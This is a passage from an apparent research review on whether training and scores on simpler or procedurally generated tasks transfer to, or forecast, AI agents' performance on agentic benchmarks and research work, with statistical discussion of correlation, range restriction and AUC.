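| Algebra | ARC (abstract visual puzzles) | 6.5% | 4.2% |

Practice on algorithms helped a great deal with algebra and geometry, but practice on logic or algebra did little or nothing for games and abstract puzzles. Some of the larger gains may come from learning to answer in the required format, which the training rewarded separately and the models learned quickly. Formatting errors could partly explain a geometry score as low as 0.8%, since a checker marks any answer it cannot read as wrong.

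Training on some tasks in a category also helped with a held-out task from the same category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic, but only from 0% to 3.3% in games. Each of these tests had just 50 questions.

The results on outside benchmarks depended on the model. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, Qwen's score on MATH rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. Similar training raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On the easier GSM8K, both models gained 0.5 points, less than half the standard error. Qwen improved much more on the harder benchmark, even though it still failed nearly a quarter of the GSM8K problems.

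Another experiment tested whether learning simple things first helps. One copy of Qwen practised spelling words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever its success rate passed 70%. Another copy practised on words of all lengths from the start. The copy that began with short words learned faster and ended up better, even on the longest words. This is good evidence that easy examples can help with harder examples of the same task, though it does not show that they are necessary, since the other copy also learned.

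Generated tasks may also help earlier in training. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) mixed generated logic, planning, grammar and equation problems into the training text of very small models. Most of the problems intended for pretraining were at the easiest setting. The models then assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers in PlatinumBench, a collection of 15 reasoning tasks, without getting worse at predicting ordinary text. The best mixture was about one third generated problems.

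Lacombe and colleagues argue that variety matters because earlier work found that practice on a single planning puzzle did not help even with small variations of it. Their models had fewer than 100 million parameters, too few to give meaningful accuracy scores, so it is unclear how many more questions a larger model would get right.

### From artificial tasks to agentic ones

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used artificial tasks to train its V3.2 model for agentic work. An AI agent built 1,827 small environments, each with its own data and tools, and 4,417 tasks to go with them. In one task, the model plans a three-day trip in which the limit on restaurant spending depends on the price of the hotel. The agent first created a simple version of each task and then made it harder. A program checked the answers.

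To measure transfer, DeepSeek trained an early version of V3.2 with reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three agentic benchmarks, including τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. A comparison model whose reinforcement learning covered only software and web search did not improve on them, so practice on one kind of agentic work does not always help with another.

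These tasks are artificial but not simple. On a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% and GPT-5 solved 62% in a single attempt. The experiment therefore shows that practice in invented environments carries over to other environments, but it doesn't show that training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, started from simpler games. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, either alone or together with Sudoku, Minesweeper and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some copies received a reward only for finishing a game, while others received one for each move that a solver program approved. The tests were ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a simulated home, and WebShop, in which the model has to buy a product that fits a description:

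| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop partial credit | WebShop full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 11.6% | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics and games, reward at the end | 11.0% | 32.8% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | 16.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% |

Most of the gain in ALFWorld came from training on mathematics. Training on games added nothing there when the reward came only at the end of the game. It added 4.5 points when the reward came after every move, but that is less than twice the standard deviation across repeated tests of the same model. In WebShop, training on games nearly doubled partial credit, but the models still almost never bought exactly the right product. The measured transfer therefore depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts partial credit or only correct purchases.

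Training a model on some tasks can also make it worse at others. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on airline and retail customer service. When the model received a reward only at the end of each task, its success on unseen airline tasks rose from 26.1% to 34.8%, but its success on telecom tasks, which it had not practised, fell from 20.2% to 13.5%. When a stronger model judged every action, telecom success rose slightly, from 20.2% to 22.5%, but the share of telecom tasks that the model solved on all three attempts (pass^3) fell from 7.0% to 4.4%.

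### Training at one level of difficulty

If complex skills build on simpler ones, training on easy questions should prepare a model for harder ones, and training on hard questions should perhaps help with easy ones too. Some earlier studies found that training on easy questions was nearly as good as training on hard ones, others found hard questions better, and at least one found that models improved mainly on questions about as difficult as those they were trained on.

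Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that human ratings of difficulty explained part of the disagreement. They instead estimated difficulty with the Rasch model, from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, then trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

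Models improved most on questions close in difficulty to those they had trained on. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and models sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on the next-easiest groups but much less well on the harder half. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse at the easy ones. GSM8K was a partial exception. Qwen models trained on one difficulty level improved moderately at others, but Llama models mostly did not.

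The small size of the groups may explain some of these weak results. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so each model trained on only about 130. Wrong answer keys may also have contributed. Cui and colleagues found them in about 1% of GSM8K problems, and many of those problems may be in the hardest group. If all of them were, roughly one in ten of that group's answers would be wrong, and training on them could easily do harm.

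The models also learned by imitating answers, not by reinforcement learning, and the easy questions were not parts of the hard ones. The experiment therefore tests whether training at one level of difficulty improves performance at another, not whether a model can combine two skills it has learned.

### Combining skills from examples

A model can have both parts of a complex skill without recognising that a task needs both. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, studied this using examples in the prompt instead of training. In one of their nine composite tasks, the symbol * before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and # after them means "swap the words", so the correct answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The prompt contained separate examples of each symbol and, in most cases, a few examples of both together.

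Unexpectedly, more examples of the separate skills lowered accuracy on the combined task for most of the 12 open models. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. More examples of the combined task raised accuracy.

In their wrong answers, models often carried out only one of the two operations, and they did this more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They seem to have made these errors because they matched the problem to the most similar examples and copied the operation shown there. Showing the intermediate steps in the combined examples did not reliably help, but marking which step each simple example belonged to did. Many of the models date from 2023, and the study does not directly show what training can achieve. Its results show that a model can perform individual operations without being able to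 combine them.

### Practising the parts or the whole

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single operations with practice on whole tasks. The tasks involved operations on lists, trees and other ways of organising data. In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole task adds further operations. If the model next deletes the item at position 0 and then inserts 5 at position 1, the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3].

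One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained only on single operations and another only on whole tasks, for the same number of steps. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but barely helped with whole tasks, while training on whole tasks improved performance on both. The same asymmetry appeared in two other models when insertions and deletions alternated.

The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine later. All copies performed the single operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the copy trained only on those operations quickly fell to nearly zero as whole tasks got longer. The copy trained on whole tasks did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply with length. Extra practice cannot explain much of this difference. The copy trained on whole tasks did get more practice overall, since each task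 contains several operations, but the other copy had almost nothing left to learn about the single operations.

Compounding errors account for part of the problem, but He and colleagues identify another cause. Under their assumptions,

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × e

Here e is the error rate on single operations like those in training. Each kind of situation has a ratio, which is the number of times it is expected to arise in a whole task divided by its share of the training examples, and C is the largest of these ratios. For a task with 20 steps, C is at least 20. It equals 20 if the training examples cover every situation in the same proportions as the task, and the chance of failure is then at most 20% when e is 1%.

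Suppose every whole task includes one situation that makes up only 1% of the training examples. C is then at least 100, and the formula guarantees nothing. The model could score 99% on single operations and still fail every whole task if all its errors occurred in that situation. A test of single operations has the same weakness if it rarely includes the situations that arise halfway through a longer task.

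It is safer to infer success on simple steps from success on the complex task than the other way around. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the result, a model that completes 90% of whole tasks must get that step right at least 90% of the time. The inference applies only to such steps, and it fails if the model can repair its mistakes.

Models may still be able to learn to combine skills. He and colleagues point to *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning can teach models to apply one text-editing function to the result of another. In their own small trial with software tools, practice on requests that needed one function call did not prepare the model well for requests that needed several, while practice on requests that needed several worked for both. But whole-task practice brought only modest gains when a new task required an unfamiliar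 skill, such as turning a story about clinic appointments into a problem about search trees.

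## Do scores on simpler tests forecast success on agentic tasks?

A simple test can usefully predict how well a model does on agentic tasks even if training on the test doesn't make the model better at them. An evaluator might use it to forecast the model's average score on an agentic benchmark, such as the share of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that it will resolve, or to forecast whether it will resolve one particular issue.

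An accurate forecast of a model's average success rate can be of little use for predicting its success on a single task. If an evaluator correctly predicts that a model will repair 60% of 500 faults, but has no further information, the evaluator can only give each fault a 60% chance of repair. This is true even if the model always repairs 300 of the faults and never repairs the other 200. The average is enough to choose between two models, but not to decide whether to give an agent a particular job.

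### Forecasting GPT-4 from weaker models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tried to forecast average agentic scores from ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and HumanEval for programming. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce each model's benchmark scores to three numbers. Among 77 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be assistants, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

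For the agentic forecast, Ruan and colleagues used finished assistants, whose scores had a similar structure. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

expected agentic score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c)

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three components, and the fit determines the weights w and the constant c. If the sum in brackets is −3, −2 and −1 for three weak models, the curve gives them scores of 5%, 12% and 27%. A stronger model with a sum of 1 would get 73%, far above any score in the data, so the forecast depends on the curve keeping its shape above 27%.

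The researchers tested their forecasts on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agentic tasks, with 27 models across both. They held out the top tenth of the models on each benchmark and fitted the curve to the rest. The forecasts for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and for GPT-4 on AgentBoard, were close to the real scores. HumanEval had a large weight for both benchmarks, so short programming exercises helped predict performance on agentic tasks at the time.

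The extrapolation is impressive, but it rests on very few hidden models. Ruan and colleagues later checked forecasts against newly released models, but they reported results on tasks such as arithmetic and mathematics problems, not agentic ones. The 27 models also varied widely, with MMLU scores from 26% for Dolly, an early open model, to 86% for GPT-4, and HumanEval scores from 0% to 90%. Such a wide spread strengthens the relationship, as does comparing old models with new ones.

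### Why a later study found almost no relationship

A year later, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *APTBench*. They compared general and agentic scores for 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, although some scores were missing. The agentic benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) and the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench. Most correlations were weak, and most were negative.

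Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92%, yet all three fixed a similar share of the software bugs.

The two studies are easier to reconcile once one looks at the range of models. Most models in the later study scored between 80 and 90% on MMLU and GSM8K. When the scores on one test barely vary, its correlation with anything else tends to shrink, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. These eight invented models show how strong it can be:

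| Model | Simple test | Agentic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4% |
| B | 45% | 10% |
| C | 60% | 22% |
| D | 75% | 30% |
| E | 86% | 62% |
| F | 87% | 50% |
| G | 88% | 54% |
| H | 89% | 40% |

The correlation between scores on the simple test and on agentic tasks is 0.93 across all eight models, but −0.88 among the best four. The simple test separates weak models from strong ones very well, but it ranks the strong ones in almost the reverse order of their agentic scores.

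If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, a formula gives the expected correlation in the narrower group:

restricted correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the standard deviation of the simple scores in the narrow group divided by that in the full group. If r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, the correlation in the narrow group falls to 0.38. In a sample of 12 models from that group, the correlation would be negative by chance about one time in nine.

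Range restriction explains weak correlations better than it explains mostly negative ones. But all the correlations in the study are calculated from the same few models, so one or two unusual models can make several correlations negative at once. DeepSeek-V3, for example, did poorly on a test of short programs but very well on both parts of τ²-bench.

Another difference is that Qin and colleagues took the general scores from base models and the agentic scores from the finished versions, whereas Ruan's team used finished models for both. Qin's team wanted to know whether a developer can recognise a promising agent early in training. But two companies could start from equally good base models and then train them very differently, one on thousands of software tasks and the other on conversation, and no test of the base models could detect that difference.

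An evaluator choosing between this month's leading models faces exactly this narrow range, so correcting for range restriction would give a misleadingly high correlation.

### Testing the parts of agentic work

Qin and colleagues also built a test with 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on online research. They took moments from successful attempts at real agentic tasks and turned them into questions that a base model can answer. A model might get the first steps of a software repair and have to pick the best next step or write the next command. In other questions, it has to identify the correct plan for installing a program, or the statements in a report that a given web page supports.

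Scores on this test had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the correlation was stronger without the questions that contain very long texts. This suggests that simple questions predict agentic work better when they come from that work, but the comparison with MMLU is not entirely fair. This test's results exclude at least four of the original 12 models, because their developers had not released the base versions. One of these is Qwen3-235B, which had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores. Removing such a model might raise MMLU's correlation too, so a fair comparison requires recalculating the general benchmarks' correlations on the same models.

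Some of the software questions also came from SWE-bench, which makes a high correlation with SWE-bench Verified less surprising. But scores on the online research questions also tracked the software scores closely, even though those questions involve no software repair. This suggests that the correlations reflect something broader than the particular skills in each question, such as a general ability or the amount of agentic material in a model's training data.

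The parts were not equally informative. All 14 base models scored between 22% and 34% on finding the faulty piece of code among four options, where guessing would give 25%. GLM-4.5 scored 0% on writing the next command in a repair, although models a hundredth of its size scored more than 20%. Its zero probably reflects the format of its answers, but it still lowers an average meant to forecast agentic ability.

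*AgentVQA* (2026), a newer benchmark of visual questions for agents, provides a similar example. Its spatial planning questions ranked 12 models in almost the same order as SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which models act in an interactive environment (rank correlation 0.895, 95% interval roughly 0.66 to 0.97). The overall *AgentVQA* ranking agreed less with three general benchmarks, with correlations of 0.67 for questions about pictures from many subjects, 0.59 for graduate-level science and 0.44 for charts. Those three correlations don't involve SpatialWorld, so a general benchmark might have predicted its ranking equally well.

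Many such correlations come from very small samples. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on studying the inner workings of language models, reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between its scores and a general index of AI ability, based on only four models. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.80. An unrelated benchmark would therefore produce a correlation that high by chance one time in six.

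### Choosing the questions that predict best

An evaluator can search benchmarks for the most predictive questions instead of using whole benchmarks. In PACE, Song and colleagues did this with 19 non-agentic benchmarks containing nearly 60,000 questions. For each of four agentic benchmarks, they chose 100 questions that tracked the agentic scores and fitted an equation to predict those scores. They used 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. To test a forecast, they chose the questions and fitted the equation using 13 of the models, then predicted the score of the one left out.

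Leaving out a model is essential when there are so few models and so many questions. If the results on all 60,000 questions were random noise, around 450 of them would still have a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 with the agentic scores of 13 models. The table compares PACE with Lasso, a standard method that selects questions and fits the equation in a single step. Error is the average gap between the forecast and the real score, in percentage points:

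| Agentic benchmark | PACE: error | PACE: rank correlation | Lasso: error | Lasso: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that require web research) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 8.6 | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (faults described partly in pictures) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose faults) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 7.8 | 0.70 |

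On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso reproduced the scores of the models it was fitted to almost perfectly, with an error of 0.00 and a correlation of 1.00. For new models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.15. With thousands of questions to choose from, Lasso could always find a combination that matched 13 or 14 known scores, whether or not those questions were related to performance on SWE-bench.

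A small error alone is therefore poor evidence of a good forecast. Lasso's ranking of new models on SWE-bench Verified was close to useless, but its average error was only 2.8 points because the models' scores were so similar. PACE's average error was 0.7 points smaller, and it ranked the models much better. A version of PACE that predicts which of two models will score higher was right 79% of the time on this benchmark and 84% on average across all four benchmarks.

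SWE-bench Verified involves repairing code from a written description, but 63 of the 100 selected questions came from a set of visual puzzles and a test of understanding web pages. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models could already do the simpler coding exercises, so those exercises no longer separated them. The selection also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a question can be included because better agents tend to fail it.

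PACE therefore identifies questions whose results correlate with agentic scores, rather than skills that agentic work requires. These questions can still forecast agentic scores as long as new models resemble the old ones. Special training on visual puzzles, for example, could make the forecast less accurate, and Song and colleagues recommend refitting PACE regularly.

### Forecasting success on one task

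A forecast for a single task is a probability of success, and evaluators commonly judge a set of these forecasts by their AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false alarms. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Suppose three successful attempts had forecasts of 90%, 70% and 40%, and three failed ones had 60%, 30% and 20%. Matching each success with each failure gives nine pairs. The success has the higher forecast in eight of them (the exception is 40% against 60%), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Halving every forecast would leave the AUC unchanged because it depends only on their order, so a good AUC does not guarantee that tasks with a forecast of 70% succeed 70% of the time.

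Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extended item response theory (IRT) to make such forecasts for software agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and working loop, so they gave each its own ability:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

Here b is the difficulty of the task. If the model's ability and the task's difficulty are both 1, a scaffold with an ability of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of success, and one with −0.5 gives 38%. A test of the model alone cannot measure that difference. The model usually matters more than the scaffold, though, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found the same for agents in eight scientific environments.

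Ordinary IRT can estimate a task's difficulty only after some agents have attempted it. Ge and colleagues predicted the difficulty of new tasks from their content, including the description, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution. A language model rated each task on questions such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and another converted the text into a list of numbers. The table shows the AUC when the forecast used both:

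| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Forecast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Combinations of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Combinations of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
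| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, and GSO tests whether agents can make programs faster. For new tasks, the baseline uses the agent's average success rate as its prediction for every task. It scores above 0.5 because it separates strong agents from weak ones. The upper limit comes from an IRT model fitted to the same results it is supposed to predict.

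Forecasts for new pairings of known models and scaffolds nearly reached the upper limit, because the difficulty of the tasks was already known from other agents. Forecasts were much worse for new tasks and worst for a new benchmark. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the difficulty of unfamiliar tasks rather than the ability of the agent. On a new benchmark, the language model's ratings alone did slightly better than the combination in the table, with 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO.

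These figures may also be too high for real work, where nobody has the correct solution in advance. In a separate comparison using a language model's ratings, the AUC for new SWE-bench Verified tasks was 0.845 with all the information and 0.786 with the task description alone. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the two AUCs were closer, at 0.799 and 0.789.

This study estimated abilities from results on other agentic tasks, not from simpler tests, so it cannot show that simpler tests would work equally well. It does show that even good prior information can be worth little. For new combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the initial estimate of ability was off by 0.79 units on average, enough to turn a true 50% chance into a forecast of 31% or 69%. An evaluator who knew nothing about the agent could get an equally good estimate by running about ten randomly chosen tasks, and after about 40 tasks the initial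 estimate no longer made a difference. An evaluator who can afford to run a few dozen real tasks may therefore gain little from an elaborate forecast based on simple tests.

### Matching a model's abilities to a task's demands

Another approach describes models and tasks in the same terms. In measurement layouts, experts write down which abilities a task requires and how its features affect success. A layout for software repair might combine the size of the repository, the clarity of the bug report and the agent's ability to search. Layouts are easy to interpret, but experts have to build them and label the tasks by hand.

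In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) automated much of this work with a method called ADeLe. A language model rates every question on 18 demands, from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. A separate scale measures how hard the answer is to guess.

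The volume rating helps separate long tasks from hard ones. A question with ten simple additions has a higher volume than a question with one, but it requires no more skill at arithmetic.

Running a model on the rated questions produces a profile of its abilities. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is too low, and its strength in the third does not make up for that. Unlike an IRT ability estimate, the profile does not depend on which other models took the test.

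The study covered 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to forecast success from the demand ratings and each model's past results. It predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were absent from the training data. According to *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, the program used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and on unfamiliar tasks it had a higher AUC than Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained for the same purpose. Its probabilities also matched the actual success rates more closely.

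*Nature* published the study in April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) highlights the study's explanation for the long dispute over whether AI models can reason. Some reasoning tests need only basic problem-solving, while others need advanced logic and specialist knowledge, so a model can pass the first kind and fail the second. An evaluator who treats the two kinds as interchangeable will therefore make poor forecasts from either.

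ADeLe is a promising way to predict results on harder questions from results on simple ones, because it identifies the demands the two share. But the experiments used ordinary benchmark questions, and Zhou and colleagues leave interactive evaluation as a later step. We don't yet know whether 18 ratings of a task's description can predict what happens when an agent takes a hundred actions and some of them fail.

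### Do agentic abilities come in a fixed order?

Surge AI, a company that sells data for training and testing AI models, has proposed a five-level hierarchy of agentic abilities. In ascending order, the levels are using tools, planning, adapting to unexpected results, staying grounded in the facts of the task, and common-sense reasoning. If models had to master these in order, an evaluator could find a model's level with simple tests and predict that it would fail at anything requiring a higher level.

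Surge's argument is that failures cluster. Weaker models fail mostly at the lower levels and stronger models mostly at the top. But the same pattern can appear when the abilities are completely independent. Suppose each task first requires correct use of tools and then common sense, and an evaluator records only the first thing that goes wrong:

| | Uses tools correctly | Shows common sense | Failures from tools | Failures from common sense |
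|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 50% | 50% of tasks | 25% of tasks |
| Strong model | 95% | 50% | 5% of tasks | 47.5% of tasks |

Although both models have the same common sense, the weak model fails mostly at basic skills such as tool use, while the strong model fails mostly at steps that require common sense. The weak model fails before its common sense is tested, so its results can't show whether common sense depends on tool use.

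An evaluator would need to test the levels separately to establish their order. The evaluator could give the weak model the results of correct tool use and leave it only the common-sense decision. If it did as well as the strong model, tool use would not be a prerequisite for common sense, even though an agent needs both to complete the task. A developer might still find the hierarchy useful as a list of what to fix next.

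### Direct comparisons with procedural tests

None of these studies correlates scores on a procedurally generated suite with the same models' scores on an agentic benchmark, and such tests appear to be rare. MMLU and GSM8K are simpler than software repair, but they are fixed benchmarks that mix knowledge, reading and reasoning. Scores on them are therefore weak evidence of how well skill at sorting lists or following a set of moves would predict success on agentic tasks.

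The closest evidence comes from PACE, whose 19 sources include PlanBench, a test of planning with problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks. PlanBench supplied 56 of the 100 questions selected for SWT-Bench, 37 for GAIA and 22 for SWE-bench Multimodal, but only 7 for SWE-bench Verified. Results on planning problems with fixed rules can therefore be informative about agentic performance, at least for some benchmarks. The counts do not show how well the overall PlanBench score would predict agentic performance, and some of the questions may have been selected because stronger agents failed them.

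*GSM-Agent* (2025) turns GSM8K's school mathematics problems into agentic tasks by making the model gather information with tools. The problems still require only simple mathematics and basic common sense, but the models differed greatly in accuracy. Allowing more interaction did not help by itself, but models that tended to return to places they had already searched did better. Scores on the original problems don't measure that habit. Some of the gaps between models may be less meaningful than they look, since the researchers ran the Claude models only once. They also excluded two models because DeepSeek expects a different format for tool calls.

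A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could write new procedural questions at several levels of difficulty, give them without tools to models that already have agentic scores, and check whether the results improve on a forecast based on release date and general benchmarks. The main obstacle is the small number of models. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.87. With 50 models, the range narrows to about 0.39 to 0.75, though it would be wider in practice because many models come from the same few families.

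## Do test scores carry over to research work?

Agentic benchmarks come with a goal and a way of scoring the result, but researchers often have to work out both. Suppose a team suspects that removing repetitive text from a model's training data would improve the model. The team has to decide whether the idea deserves scarce computing time, then design and run a small trial. If a small model trained on the cleaned text scores half a point higher, the team has to judge whether to repeat the trial, move to a larger model or drop the idea. It may take weeks to find out whether they chose well. A benchmark would probably include only the middle of this process, giving the agent the text and a score to beat.

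OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) uses a taxonomy from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI's agents did more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what they wrote. That alone doesn't show that agents plan badly, since researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

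OpenAI points out that a failure in any phase of research can hold up the whole process, so excellent code cannot make up for a badly chosen question. When METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

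### METR's tests of judgment

The newsletter Understanding AI observed that METR's earlier tasks were well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, and much human work is none of these. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

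The results on judgment were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

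However, models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model can presumably meet that bar without being useful to METR's own staff. Being useful also depends on knowing which tests METR already has and what it needs next. An outside expert without that knowledge might not be useful either, so the fairest comparison would be with people who had the same information as the models.

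A model's ability to score arguments is easier to measure. METR used a test of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the test from 560 texts that each defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects such as decision theory and AI safety. People still dispute the right answers in these fields, but experts can judge how good a particular argument is. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'.

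The experts gave 2,140 ratings, about one and a half per argument, so their disagreements limit how high anyone can score. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5, a model that perfectly predicted the experts' average opinion would correlate at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with one expert's ratings, and another expert would correlate at only 0.5. Because disagreement lowers people's scores as well as models', it doesn't obviously explain why a model would do worse than people.

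Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Measuring a time horizon requires a clear pass or fail and a human completion time for every task, but it is hard to say when somebody has finished judging an argument.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how its agents did on tasks its researchers gave them. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

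In METR's formula, success depends on a slope and on how long a task takes people. The odds of success were about 3.8 to 1 for monitoring and 1 to 3 for inference code, a ratio of about 11. For task length alone to explain this gap, the coding tasks would have to take people 11 times as long with a slope of 1, or 11.3^(1/0.6) ≈ 57 times as long with the slope of about 0.6 that METR's results imply for Claude Opus 4.6. Two tasks that both take between two and four hours can differ in length by a factor of two at most, so human time alone cannot rank research tasks by difficulty for an agent.

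The word "jagged" in OpenAI's title refers to this unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* for models that reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They propose describing a model with a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. Such a profile would be more useful to an employer than OpenAI's 46%, which isn't close to the success rate on either kind of task above.

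The time a task takes humans predicts model success even less well across fields. According to a January 2026 note by METR, time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. Payment isn't a reliable substitute for time either. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

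OpenAI's figures also need careful reading. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably often the ones that call for the most judgment. Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they did fewer than 30% unaided.

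Researchers also change which tasks they give agents. They may assign harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, or they may learn what agents do badly and stop assigning it, which would exaggerate the progress.

### How large is the gap between tests and real work?

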